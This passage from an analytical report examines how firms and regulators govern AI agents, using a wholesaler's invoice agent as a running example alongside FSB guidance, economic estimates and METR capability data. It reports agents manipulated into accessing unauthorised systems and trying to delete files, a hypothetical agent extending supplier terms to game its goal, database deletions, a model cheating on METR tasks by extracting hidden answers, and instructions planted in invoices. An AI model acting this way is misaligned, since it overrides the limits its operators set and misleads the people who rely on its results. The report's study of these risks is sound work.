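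The FSB dropped the phrase from the final text, published on 15 October. According to the broadcaster CNA, the FSB instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB also asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and said more intensive oversight was critical in higher-risk uses. It attributed the stronger advice to feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring.

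The final report gives further reasons to doubt the comparison with staff. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if the agents gain new tools or receive new prompts. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study of a large life insurer, whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they were not authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

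The revision changed less in practice than the headlines suggested. The June draft had already recommended human approval for high-risk actions, so the final text strengthened an existing control and removed an analogy. GFMA thought the label distracted from the controls a firm needs, whereas the FSB's new wording is a warning about how agents behave. A bank could have every control on GFMA's list and still be surprised by an agent that misinterpreted its goal.

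The wholesaler decides which payments need approval by size alone. A risk-based rule would also require approval for the first payment to any new account and for any payment soon after a change of bank details, however small. Fraudsters who impersonate suppliers often ask for that change, and a £900 invoice would not need approval under the £5,000 threshold.

### Which personnel controls carry over

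Comparing AI agents with staff is still useful if a firm considers each control separately. Controls that restrict what someone can do, or record what they did, mostly work for agents too, because they do not depend on the person's motives or understanding. Most of the equivalents below come from the FSB's draft.

| Control on a new clerk | Equivalent for the invoice agent | Where the comparison weakens |
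|---|---|---|
| Job description | A list of permitted actions, and of those that need approval | The list has to rule out things that nobody would need to tell a clerk |
| A personal login that suits the job | Its own identifier, with least privilege | The right access may differ from one task to the next |
| References | Checks on the developer | The developer may not disclose how it trained or tested the model |
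| Probation | Tests, including attempts to make the agent break its rules | A new model, tool or prompt can make the results out of date |
| Supervision | Approval for risky payments, spot checks and an audit log | The agent takes too many steps for a person to follow each one |
| Offboarding | Cancelling its logins and stored passwords | The agent has no leaving date unless somebody sets one |

Offboarding is easy to neglect. GFMA suggested that the FSB add a case study on retiring an AI system, because industry practice is still maturing. When a clerk resigns, the firm knows her last day and can close her accounts, but an agent may keep using a forgotten login, particularly if its human owner has moved to another job. The wholesaler could review the agent's access whenever the accounts payable manager changes and give each login an expiry date.

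Deterrence does not work on an agent, because it has no wages or reputation of its own to lose. This weakens some controls that seem to have nothing to do with punishment. Suppose the wholesaler checks one payment in ten. A dishonest clerk who knows this may decide not to steal at all, so the check also protects the nine unchecked payments. If an agent makes 20 wrong payments out of 2,000, the check will find two on average, but it will not make the agent more careful. A fault is often easier to correct in software than in a person, and one correction can fix every copy of the agent, but the firm has to find the fault first. It may therefore need to check more of an agent's work than of an experienced clerk's.

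Employers also rely on common sense that they share with their staff. Suppose the manager tells the agent to make sure no invoice is overdue at the end of the month. A clerk would understand that she wants the bills paid. The agent can edit the supplier register, and if the register holds payment terms, the agent might extend a supplier's terms from 30 days to 60 so that nothing counts as overdue. No manager would think to forbid a clerk to do this. Language models have learned a lot of ordinary business knowledge, and an agent would probably interpret the instruction correctly most of the time, but the manager can't rely on that as she would with a colleague.

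She could write longer instructions, but she is unlikely to anticipate every misreading. Removing the agent's ability to edit the register is more reliable, because it blocks this shortcut and others nobody has imagined. Approval triggers help for a similar reason. A clerk will often ask someone before acting on an instruction that seems odd, but the firm has to decide in advance when an agent must stop and ask.

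### Rules that leave agents out

Some existing rules exclude AI agents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on those rules. In April 2026, three US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC) issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 26-2. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or treats customers badly because a model, such as one that scores loan applications, is wrong or misused. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. Banks therefore have to look elsewhere for guidance on validating their agents.

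Defenders of the current approach can reply that banks are still responsible for governing the systems the guidance excludes, as the guidance itself affirms. They can add that rules for conventional models may fit agents badly. GFMA notes that most of the large language models in use at banks come from a few outside suppliers, which do not give banks access to their training data or testing methods. Banks could not comply with a rule that required them to inspect that data.

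This reply is correct about a bank's responsibility, but it doesn't explain how to meet it. A large bank can develop its own method, while a small one may have to trust whatever its supplier recommends. Joshi and colleagues mention that the US standards institute, NIST, has started an initiative on standards for agents, so detailed help is still to come. Joshi and colleagues are developing software to fill the gap, so they have a reason to emphasise it, but the exclusion is documented.

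A more serious difficulty is that a firm may be responsible for an agent it cannot properly inspect. GFMA complains that banks depend on developers for information but may lack the bargaining power to demand it, and that in many countries banking rules do not directly cover those developers. It wants developers to publish standard documents about their models and give timely notice of important changes. It also wants continuous monitoring in addition to approval before deployment, because what an agent can do may change afterwards. So even a trade body that opposes a separate regime thinks ordinary practice needs additions. Some could come through existing powers, such as the UK's legal framework for overseeing suppliers that are critical to the financial system.

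Ordinary management can also fail gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent to support decisions and then relax its confirmation requirements a little at a time. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system, but the firm governs it as if it were still a cautious pilot project. The wholesaler might raise its approval threshold from £5,000 to £10,000 during a busy month, never lower it, and then raise it again a year later. The accounts payable manager could prevent this by recording who authorised each increase and setting a date for the old limit to return.

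## The case that the importance of agents is overstated

People who want urgent action on agents and people who trust existing law both tend to assume that agents will do a large share of organisations' work. Others doubt this, for four independent reasons. They argue that organisations change slowly, that the tasks AI can profitably do are a small part of the economy, that sellers exaggerate what their products can do, and that talk of autonomous machines hides the people and firms who run them.

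### Slow change inside organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but they expect its effects to take decades because AI methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. Better models arrive quickly, but a firm can't use a model until somebody builds a product around it, and the product changes little until the firm changes how it works.

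In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan divides adoption into early adoption, when people try a tool in their existing jobs, and adaptation, when organisations rebuild the work around it. Adaptation is the slowest stage, and he thinks it has hardly begun even in software, where programmers took up coding agents early. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one but kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, which brought little benefit. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, in which power was delivered wherever the work needed it and the factory was organised around the assembly line.

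Narayanan thinks people make the same mistake when they hope agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. The wholesaler made this mistake by giving the invoice agent a clerk's job and login. It could instead ask suppliers to send invoices in a standard format that a script can match to the orders, leaving only the disputes to the agent. But then hundreds of suppliers would have to change their systems too, and some would take years.

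Faster agents also don't shorten every part of a job. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into deciding what to build, building it and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. Agents mostly speed up the building, which may explain why, in one study the essay cites, programmers with agents wrote eight times as much code but put out only 30% more releases.

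Unreliability slows adoption too. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team counted an agent as reliable if it performed consistently, coped with small changes in its surroundings, could tell when it had failed, and failed in ways that people could repair. Suppose the invoice agent handles 98% of its 2,000 monthly invoices correctly. If the 40 it gets wrong are always the ones in foreign currencies, the firm can send those to a clerk and trust the rest, but if the errors are random, somebody has to check all 2,000. Narayanan complains that the usual tests give both agents the same score. His own figures also need care, because a ten-point rise matters more near the top of the scale, where going from 85% to 95% would remove two-thirds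 of the failures.

He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, running without a person, and doing high-stakes work. The wholesaler has a similar arrangement, in which its agent pays small bills alone but needs approval for large ones.

The comparison with electricity has a weakness, because a factory owner had to rebuild the factory, while a firm may receive agents in an update to software it already uses. In August 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include agents for specific tasks by 2026, up from less than 5%. That would be much faster than the adoption of electric motors. But firms could still adapt slowly, because an application can include an agent that nobody switches on, and a firm can use agents in every department while keeping the same forms, meetings and approvals.

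Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a break with past experience, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves, as several companies intend. Even then, he says, many obstacles would remain outside the laboratory, such as the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials of a treatment often take. His team has been testing how close agents are to doing AI research by giving them problems that researchers have already written up but not published. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are few, and the finding could soon go out of date, so self-improving AI could still prove a forecast that spans decades wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may want that, but it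 doesn't affect how fast a firm can reorganise.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a modest estimate by a different route. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024, he asked how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result that lets economists add up small savings across an economy:

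productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If certain tasks account for 5% of an economy's costs and become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 1% less. Acemoglu put the share of tasks at 4.6% and the average saving at 14.4%, which gives a total saving of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Even large savings on a narrow set of tasks therefore add little to the total. A wholesaler that spends 2% of its budget on processing invoices can't save more than 2% by automating that work, even if the agent is perfect and free.

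The share is small because it includes only tasks that AI can perform profitably within ten years. An article from MIT Sloan rounds it to 5% and reports that Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by around 1%. The article contrasts this with Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7% over the same period and the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs. The IMF's estimate conflicts less with Acemoglu's than it seems to, because AI can affect a job without making most of its tasks cheaper.

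Agents could raise both inputs. An agent can act as well as write, so it can do tasks that a chatbot cannot, and it may save more labour on each task, depending on how much checking it needs. Suppose a firm's clerks process 2,000 invoices a month at ten minutes each, which takes about 333 hours. If the firm uses an agent instead and spends 200 hours checking every payment, it saves 40% of that labour. If it checks one payment in ten, it saves 94%, before counting the cost of the agent and of any errors the firm misses. The economic gain from agents therefore depends partly on how much supervision firms think they can do without.

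The table reworks the sum with larger values, which are illustrations and not forecasts.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Twice the share of tasks | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Twice the share and twice the saving | 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| A fifth of all tasks, 30% cheaper | 20% | 30% | 6.0% | 0.58% |

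The bottom row is close to Goldman Sachs's figure, although Goldman Sachs was forecasting GDP and the calculation gives productivity. So someone who accepts Acemoglu's formula can still expect a large effect if they choose larger inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses his framework with inputs from more recent studies and covers a wider range of occupations. Acemoglu's 0.66% is best read as what the estimates available in 2024, when few firms had agents, implied.

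A deeper objection is that the formula omits the gains that matter most. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover the whole economy but dismisses research and development in a sentence. If AI let more fields of science make advances by spending money on computing, the post argues, the rate of productivity growth could double. The criticism of the paper's scope is fair. A sum over today's tasks leaves out drugs that nobody has discovered, and even work such as chasing every short delivery, which the wholesaler's clerks never had time for. But the doubling is a possibility, not an estimate, and it depends on what AI can contribute to research, which has little to do with paying invoices. For most organisations that use agents in the office, the modest calculation is more relevant.

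### Agent washing and inflated claims

Agent washing, or selling chatbots and automation as agents, makes agents look more common than they are. In 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies that claimed to sell agents really did, according to The Nation's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said many uses sold as agentic don't require an agent. A buyer can test a product by asking whether the model or a programmer chooses the product's next step.

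In June 2025 Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Verma said that most projects at the time were early experiments, driven mainly by hype. The forecast has more than a year left, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. Even if it comes true, it won't show that agents are unimportant. Firms abandon many early projects with any new technology, and it is hard to tell whether 40% is high without the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects. Inadequate risk controls are also a reason to govern agents better.

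Gartner is not consistently sceptical about agents. It also predicts, according to The National CIO Review, that they will handle at least 15% of daily work decisions by 2028. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology, and its announcement of the cancellations also advertised its September conference, where analysts would discuss agents. The fear of wasting money and the fear of missing out both give clients a reason to attend.

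Developers have even more to gain from large claims. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. The claim was inflated. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined Google's account and found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied from the many student operating systems available online. Kapoor and colleagues still credited Google for publishing the cost, and accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can keep working on certain long tasks with little or no help.

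Companies that buy AI can also benefit from exaggerating its effects. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder cited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block was under heavy financial pressure after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. They also cite New York State, which in March 2025 began asking employers who file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may have reasons not to report AI's role, though, and the notices don't cover jobs that a firm leaves unfilled. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI affects employment more through slower hiring than through dismissals.

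All of this is good reason to distrust announcements about agents, but it is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because 130 genuine suppliers could easily supply thousands of firms with working agents.

### The people behind the agent

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to how people talk about AI in general. In *The AI Con* (2025), they accuse technology companies of using hype to justify taking data and to replace meaningful work with jobs that treat people like machines. In a summary of the book, they describe chatbots as a "parlor trick" that works because of how people interpret language. They want people to stop describing software in human terms. According to a review in Inside Story, they reject even the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, partly because it implies that the program can perceive.

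The same objection applies to talk of autonomous agents. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and the invoice agent pays him £4,800. The manager might tell her director that the agent decided to trust a forged email. But the firm chose to let the agent read messages from strangers while it held a login that could change bank details, somebody set the approval threshold at £5,000, and the software company sold a product that could work that way. Saying that the agent decided suits everyone who made these choices, because it makes the choices harder to see.

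Bender and Hanna are less convincing when they call the technology a trick. An agent that traces four missing valves and pays the right bill has done useful work, whether or not it understands what a valve is. One can also take an agent's independence seriously and still blame people for what it does, as Chan and colleagues do. The critique is still a useful reminder to ask, after any accident, who gave the agent its permissions and who profited from the arrangement.

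Bender and Hanna think AI is overhyped, but they still want it regulated. According to GeekWire, they favour new rules on transparency, disclosure and accountability, and want people to be able to correct automated decisions without delay.

### Small gains and large losses

Governing agents can still matter a great deal even if they add little to the economy. Economists estimate the gain by averaging savings over many tasks, whereas the harm one agent can do depends largely on its permissions. Suppose the invoice agent saves the wholesaler 100 hours a month at £20 an hour, or £2,000. A fraudulent payment of £50,000, the most its login allows, would wipe out 25 months of savings. The loss would barely show up in productivity statistics, because fraud moves money without necessarily changing what the economy produces.

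A weak agent may be more dangerous than a capable one with the same login, because it makes more mistakes, such as misreading invoices. But a more capable agent may find a route to its goal that nobody thought to block. In both cases the firm can reduce the possible loss by removing permissions the agent doesn't need. Mitchell and colleagues also link the risk to how much control people give up, which has no fixed relation to how much an agent produces.

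Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations adopt it slowly. They say the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. They have in mind criminals who have their own AI, but a fraudster without any could also turn the wholesaler's agent against it by planting instructions in an invoice.

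The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted theirs, shows that the two questions can have different answers. He agrees that AI is changing employment slowly but thinks its risks justify extraordinary government action, because new capabilities can surprise even the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such action tends to restrict activity before anyone has shown harm, burden companies that did not cause the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society. Their objections are to government action, so they don't apply to a firm that limits its own agent's login.

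Slow adaptation may even increase the need for governance. If a firm installs an agent in a week and takes ten years to reorganise, it will run the agent for ten years inside a process designed for people. The wholesaler's register offers only one kind of login because, until recently, everyone who used it was a clerk the firm had interviewed and could dismiss.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but stays in charge of it. They are relaxed about reports of coding agents deleting company databases, which they think made the news because such carelessness is unusual. But they also say that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes tasks without proper supervision, which they call one of the most critical gaps in knowledge.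 Without that data, it is hard to be sure the deletions are rare, especially as firms have little reason to publicise their own.

The size of the economic effect matters to governments. If few firms give agents real work, a national licensing scheme would cost a great deal for each accident it prevented. But a firm that has already given an agent access to its bank account needs the same controls however many other firms have done the same.

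### Five disputed questions

The three positions differ on five questions. People who share a position don't agree on everything, so the table gives only the answer each group tends towards.

| Question | Governing agents is urgent | Existing law and management are enough | The importance of agents is overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic effect:** how much work do agents do, and what has it changed? | Firms are handing over work quickly and may find it hard to take back | A firm has the same duties however much work its agents do | The gains will be modest, or will take decades |
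| **Harm:** do agents exceed their delegated authority, and what damage results? | Agents cause harm in ways that firms do not foresee | Staff and older software make costly mistakes too | The worst failures are rare, and hype hides ordinary faults in products |
| **Supervision:** can people notice and stop an agent's mistakes? | Agents work too fast, and reviewers begin to approve by reflex | Spot checks, approval rules and reconciliation catch most errors | People will stay in charge, because unreliable agents need them |
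| **Technical limits:** can a firm restrict an agent whatever its model requests? | An agent's discretion makes it hard to know which permissions to remove | Least privilege and separation of duties are familiar and still work | Many tasks need only a script, which is easier to restrict |
| **Responsibility:** who answers when an agent causes harm? | Blame can spread across so many parties that nobody answers | The deployer already answers for what its tools do | Talk of autonomy hides the firms and people who made the decisions |

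## How much work agents do and what it has changed

Estimates of how many firms use AI run from about one in five to nearly nine in ten. Most count any use, including a clerk asking a chatbot to shorten an email. Fewer count agents, and almost none measure how often agents act without a person's approval. A survey of AI use therefore counts the wholesaler, whose agent pays small bills on its own, the same as a neighbouring firm with one chatbot subscription.

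### Any use of AI

The best-known American figure for business use of AI comes from a survey the U.S. Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Businesses report whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said yes. The share reached about 22% in early August and 25% by 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

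These percentages count every firm once, and most firms are small. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but that these firms employ only 27% of workers. If nine firms with ten employees each used no AI and a tenth firm with 110 employees did, only 10% of the firms would use AI, but 55% of the employees would work at a firm that did.

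*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, made that adjustment to the real data. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure for last winter from 18% to 32%. But an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey of executives, also weighted by employees, produced 78% in November 2025. Allen thinks the biggest reason for such gaps is that the surveys sample and count different things. Weighting closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, so the questions and respondents probably matter a good deal too.

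The Atlanta survey gave executives a list of technologies to tick, including robotics and image processing, which may have reminded them of uses they had forgotten. The Census asks a single yes-or-no question, and about a tenth of its respondents say they don't know. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using AI. Wording alone can also change the results substantially. In September 2025 the Census was still asking about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. By February 2026, under a broader question, about 30% did (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Some of that rise may be real growth, but nobody can separate it from the effect of the new question.

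### Use of agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

An organisation counts as scaling agents if it has moved beyond a pilot in just one function. A bank could be among the 40% because its IT help desk uses agents, even if its payments department has none. In the functions where agents are most common, such as IT and knowledge management, only about 12% of all respondents reported scaling them.

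In McKinsey's survey, 22% of smaller organisations were scaling agents, while in the Census survey, 22% of firms were using any AI in August. The two surveys are unlikely to describe the same firms, because that would mean every American firm using AI was also scaling agents. McKinsey counts people's answers, weights them by each country's share of world GDP, and draws over a third of them from very large organisations. Its "smaller" group also includes firms with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

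| Result | What counts as use | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (August 2026) | Any AI in the past two weeks | US firms, each counted once |
| 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) | Any AI in a business function | US firms, weighted by employees |
| 41% (November 2025) | Generative AI at work | US workers |
| 78% (November 2025) | Any AI technology on a list | US firms, weighted by employees |
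| 40% (May to June 2026) | Scaling agents in at least one function | Respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, worldwide |

McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives believe their rivals are ahead. Its survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, but respondents had to decide whether their own software fitted that description. A firm that had bought a chatbot marketed as an agent could easily have said yes.

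Small firms seem to use agents much less than AI in general. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for American small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, and its *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% used agentic AI. Owners who have taken a business course are not typical, which may partly explain why their 86% is so far above the Census rate. The 18% may be too low, because a separate category, which 54% chose, covered AI features inside existing software and gave QuickBooks AI Agents as an example. Some owners may therefore have an agent in their accounting package without thinking of it as one. About three-quarters of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees should use it.

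### Agents that act without approval

None of these surveys reports how often an agent's action takes effect before anyone approves it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a rough indication, since 66% of the users it covers use AI only to augment tasks that people still do. The remaining third would include users whose agents pay bills by themselves, but also many whose software has no autonomy.

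The best evidence about agents that work alone comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish coding agents that work alongside a programmer from those that work on a task without oversight until they finish. The second kind may work for hours, but it still submits its code as a proposed change, which a person must review and approve before it becomes part of the project. McKinsey's 40% could likewise include many organisations where a person approves everything an agent produces.

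A firm can use its audit log to measure how much its agent does without approval, but the result depends on whether it counts actions or money. Suppose that 40 of the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly payments are above £5,000 and need approval. The agent then makes 98% of payments without approval. If the large payments average £20,000 and the others £400, that 98% accounts for only about half of the money. A good survey would collect both percentages and cover irreversible actions separately.

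### Effects on productivity and profit

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone to confirm their identities and do not pay them, which discourages impostors.

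The executives estimated how AI had affected their own firm over the past three years by choosing one of five answers, from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. More than 90% said AI had not changed employment, and 89% said it had not changed productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues converted the answers into numbers, counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29% in three years and left employment almost unchanged. The productivity gain is about 0.1% a year, similar to Acemoglu's estimate, though he measured productivity differently.

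The same executives expect much larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. American executives expect the largest productivity gain, at 2.3%. Even so, 60% of all firms expect no effect on productivity. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

This is good evidence that AI as a whole had changed little in most firms by the end of 2025. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the questions covered every kind of AI and a period when few firms had agents. An executive may also fail to notice a small effect, such as a 1% change in sales from AI at a firm whose sales move up or down by 10% in an ordinary year. If the wholesaler's clerks used the time they saved to chase short deliveries, the firm would be better run but sales per employee might not change.

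McKinsey's results for profit are similar. In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as in 2025, although more organisations were using AI widely. The share that attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its value significant also stayed at about 6%, which gives no sign that gains were growing at the organisations that already had them.

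80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. They may be overestimating, but workers can become more productive without raising their firm's profit. A clerk who finishes half an hour early each day adds nothing to profit unless the firm sells more, hires fewer people or gives her other valuable work. AI also costs money to run, and a fifth of respondents said their organisation had limited its use for that reason.

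### From more code to finished software

Agents have had the most effect in programming, where researchers can also see how much of a gain remains at the end of a process. Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They followed more than 100,000 programmers and compared each one who adopted a tool with a similar programmer in the same week a year earlier. Comparing with the previous year avoided a control group that might have been using AI privately.

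Programmers with all the tools, including agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as much raw code as before. They recorded 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of changes, and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen overall, but their total use in the first three months had not risen in any of the four.

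Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks at the stages that people still carry out, such as review. The estimates fit a formula in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (an elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all). For a single stage of work, with equal weight on each input, the formula is:

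output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to deal with the code. The equal weights are an illustration, and the full model links several such stages. To gain much more, a firm has to speed up the human part or do less of it.

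The study leaves out most software that firms write for their own use, which limits what it can show about agents inside organisations, and it measures quality only through ratings and downloads. Programmers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, although Demirer and colleagues matched people on their earlier activity and found no difference in trend before adoption. Findings from other research on coding agents differ on how much the tools raise productivity, and even on whether they do. Becker and colleagues (2025), whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found in a randomised trial that agentic tools made experienced programmers 19% less productive, while other studies found gains of 35% to 40%.

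### Jobs

Few firms say that AI has reduced their workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related decreases in only 2% of American firms last winter. In Goldman Sachs's survey of small businesses, 6% of owners who used AI had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added some. McKinsey's figure is higher, at 14%, but all its respondents worked for organisations that used AI, many of them very large.

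Firms have also overestimated job cuts from AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, more than twice the share who later reported that it had. This year 39% expect a reduction. Some may be right, but the earlier overestimate is a reason to discount the forecasts in *Firm Data on AI* as well.

The average effect can be near zero even when the effect on one group is larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, estimated in 2025 from American payroll records that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16%. If that group made up 2% of a firm's staff, a 16% fall would reduce the total by only about 0.3%, and an executive might well report no effect. Firms can also shrink such a group without dismissing anyone. British firms that expected AI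 to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

The estimate allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. It is less able to rule out other reasons why firms might want fewer junior staff in particular occupations, such as having hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, which may differ from what employers use it for. Yotzov and colleagues also cite Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment in Denmark as of 2024. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns a small group of young Americans and the other Danish workers and workplaces more generally, but neither isolates the effect of agents.

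### What agents are able to do

If agents could do little, that alone would explain why their effects are small. The best-known measure of their ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year.

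An agent with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person eight hours, so the figure does not mean that a firm can leave it alone for a working day. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as tasks get longer. The table shows a hypothetical model with an eight-hour horizon that reaches 80% success on tasks a fifth as long.

| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
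|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 96 minutes |
| 90% | 37 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes |

On the same curve, the model would succeed at about 97% of ten-minute tasks. If processing an invoice were such a task, the wholesaler's agent would get about 70 of its 2,000 invoices wrong each month. This is only an illustration, because invoices differ from METR's tasks and a curve is a poor guide to rare failures. An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful where its work is easy to check. A programmer can test an agent's code and ask the agent to try again, but the wholesaler may learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains.

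METR itself has warned about the measure. In June 2026 it reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating (METR, 2026). It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon is longer if such attempts count as successes than if they count as failures, so a single figure can be misleading.

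METR revised its chart in November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The invoice agent's job includes matching invoices to orders, which software can check, and deciding whether to believe a supplier's story about a late van, which takes judgement.

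Results from real workplaces also look less impressive than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that agents manage much shorter tasks at work than benchmarks imply. He says the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

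METR's own study of Anthropic points the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's commentary on that study, reports an estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR redacted some of the findings, so outsiders cannot fully check them. Anthropic's experience may show what is possible at a firm that employs people who build agents for a living and can reorganise their work around them. But even if the estimate is right, that experience is a poor guide to what a wholesaler will achieve next year.

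### A delay or a small effect

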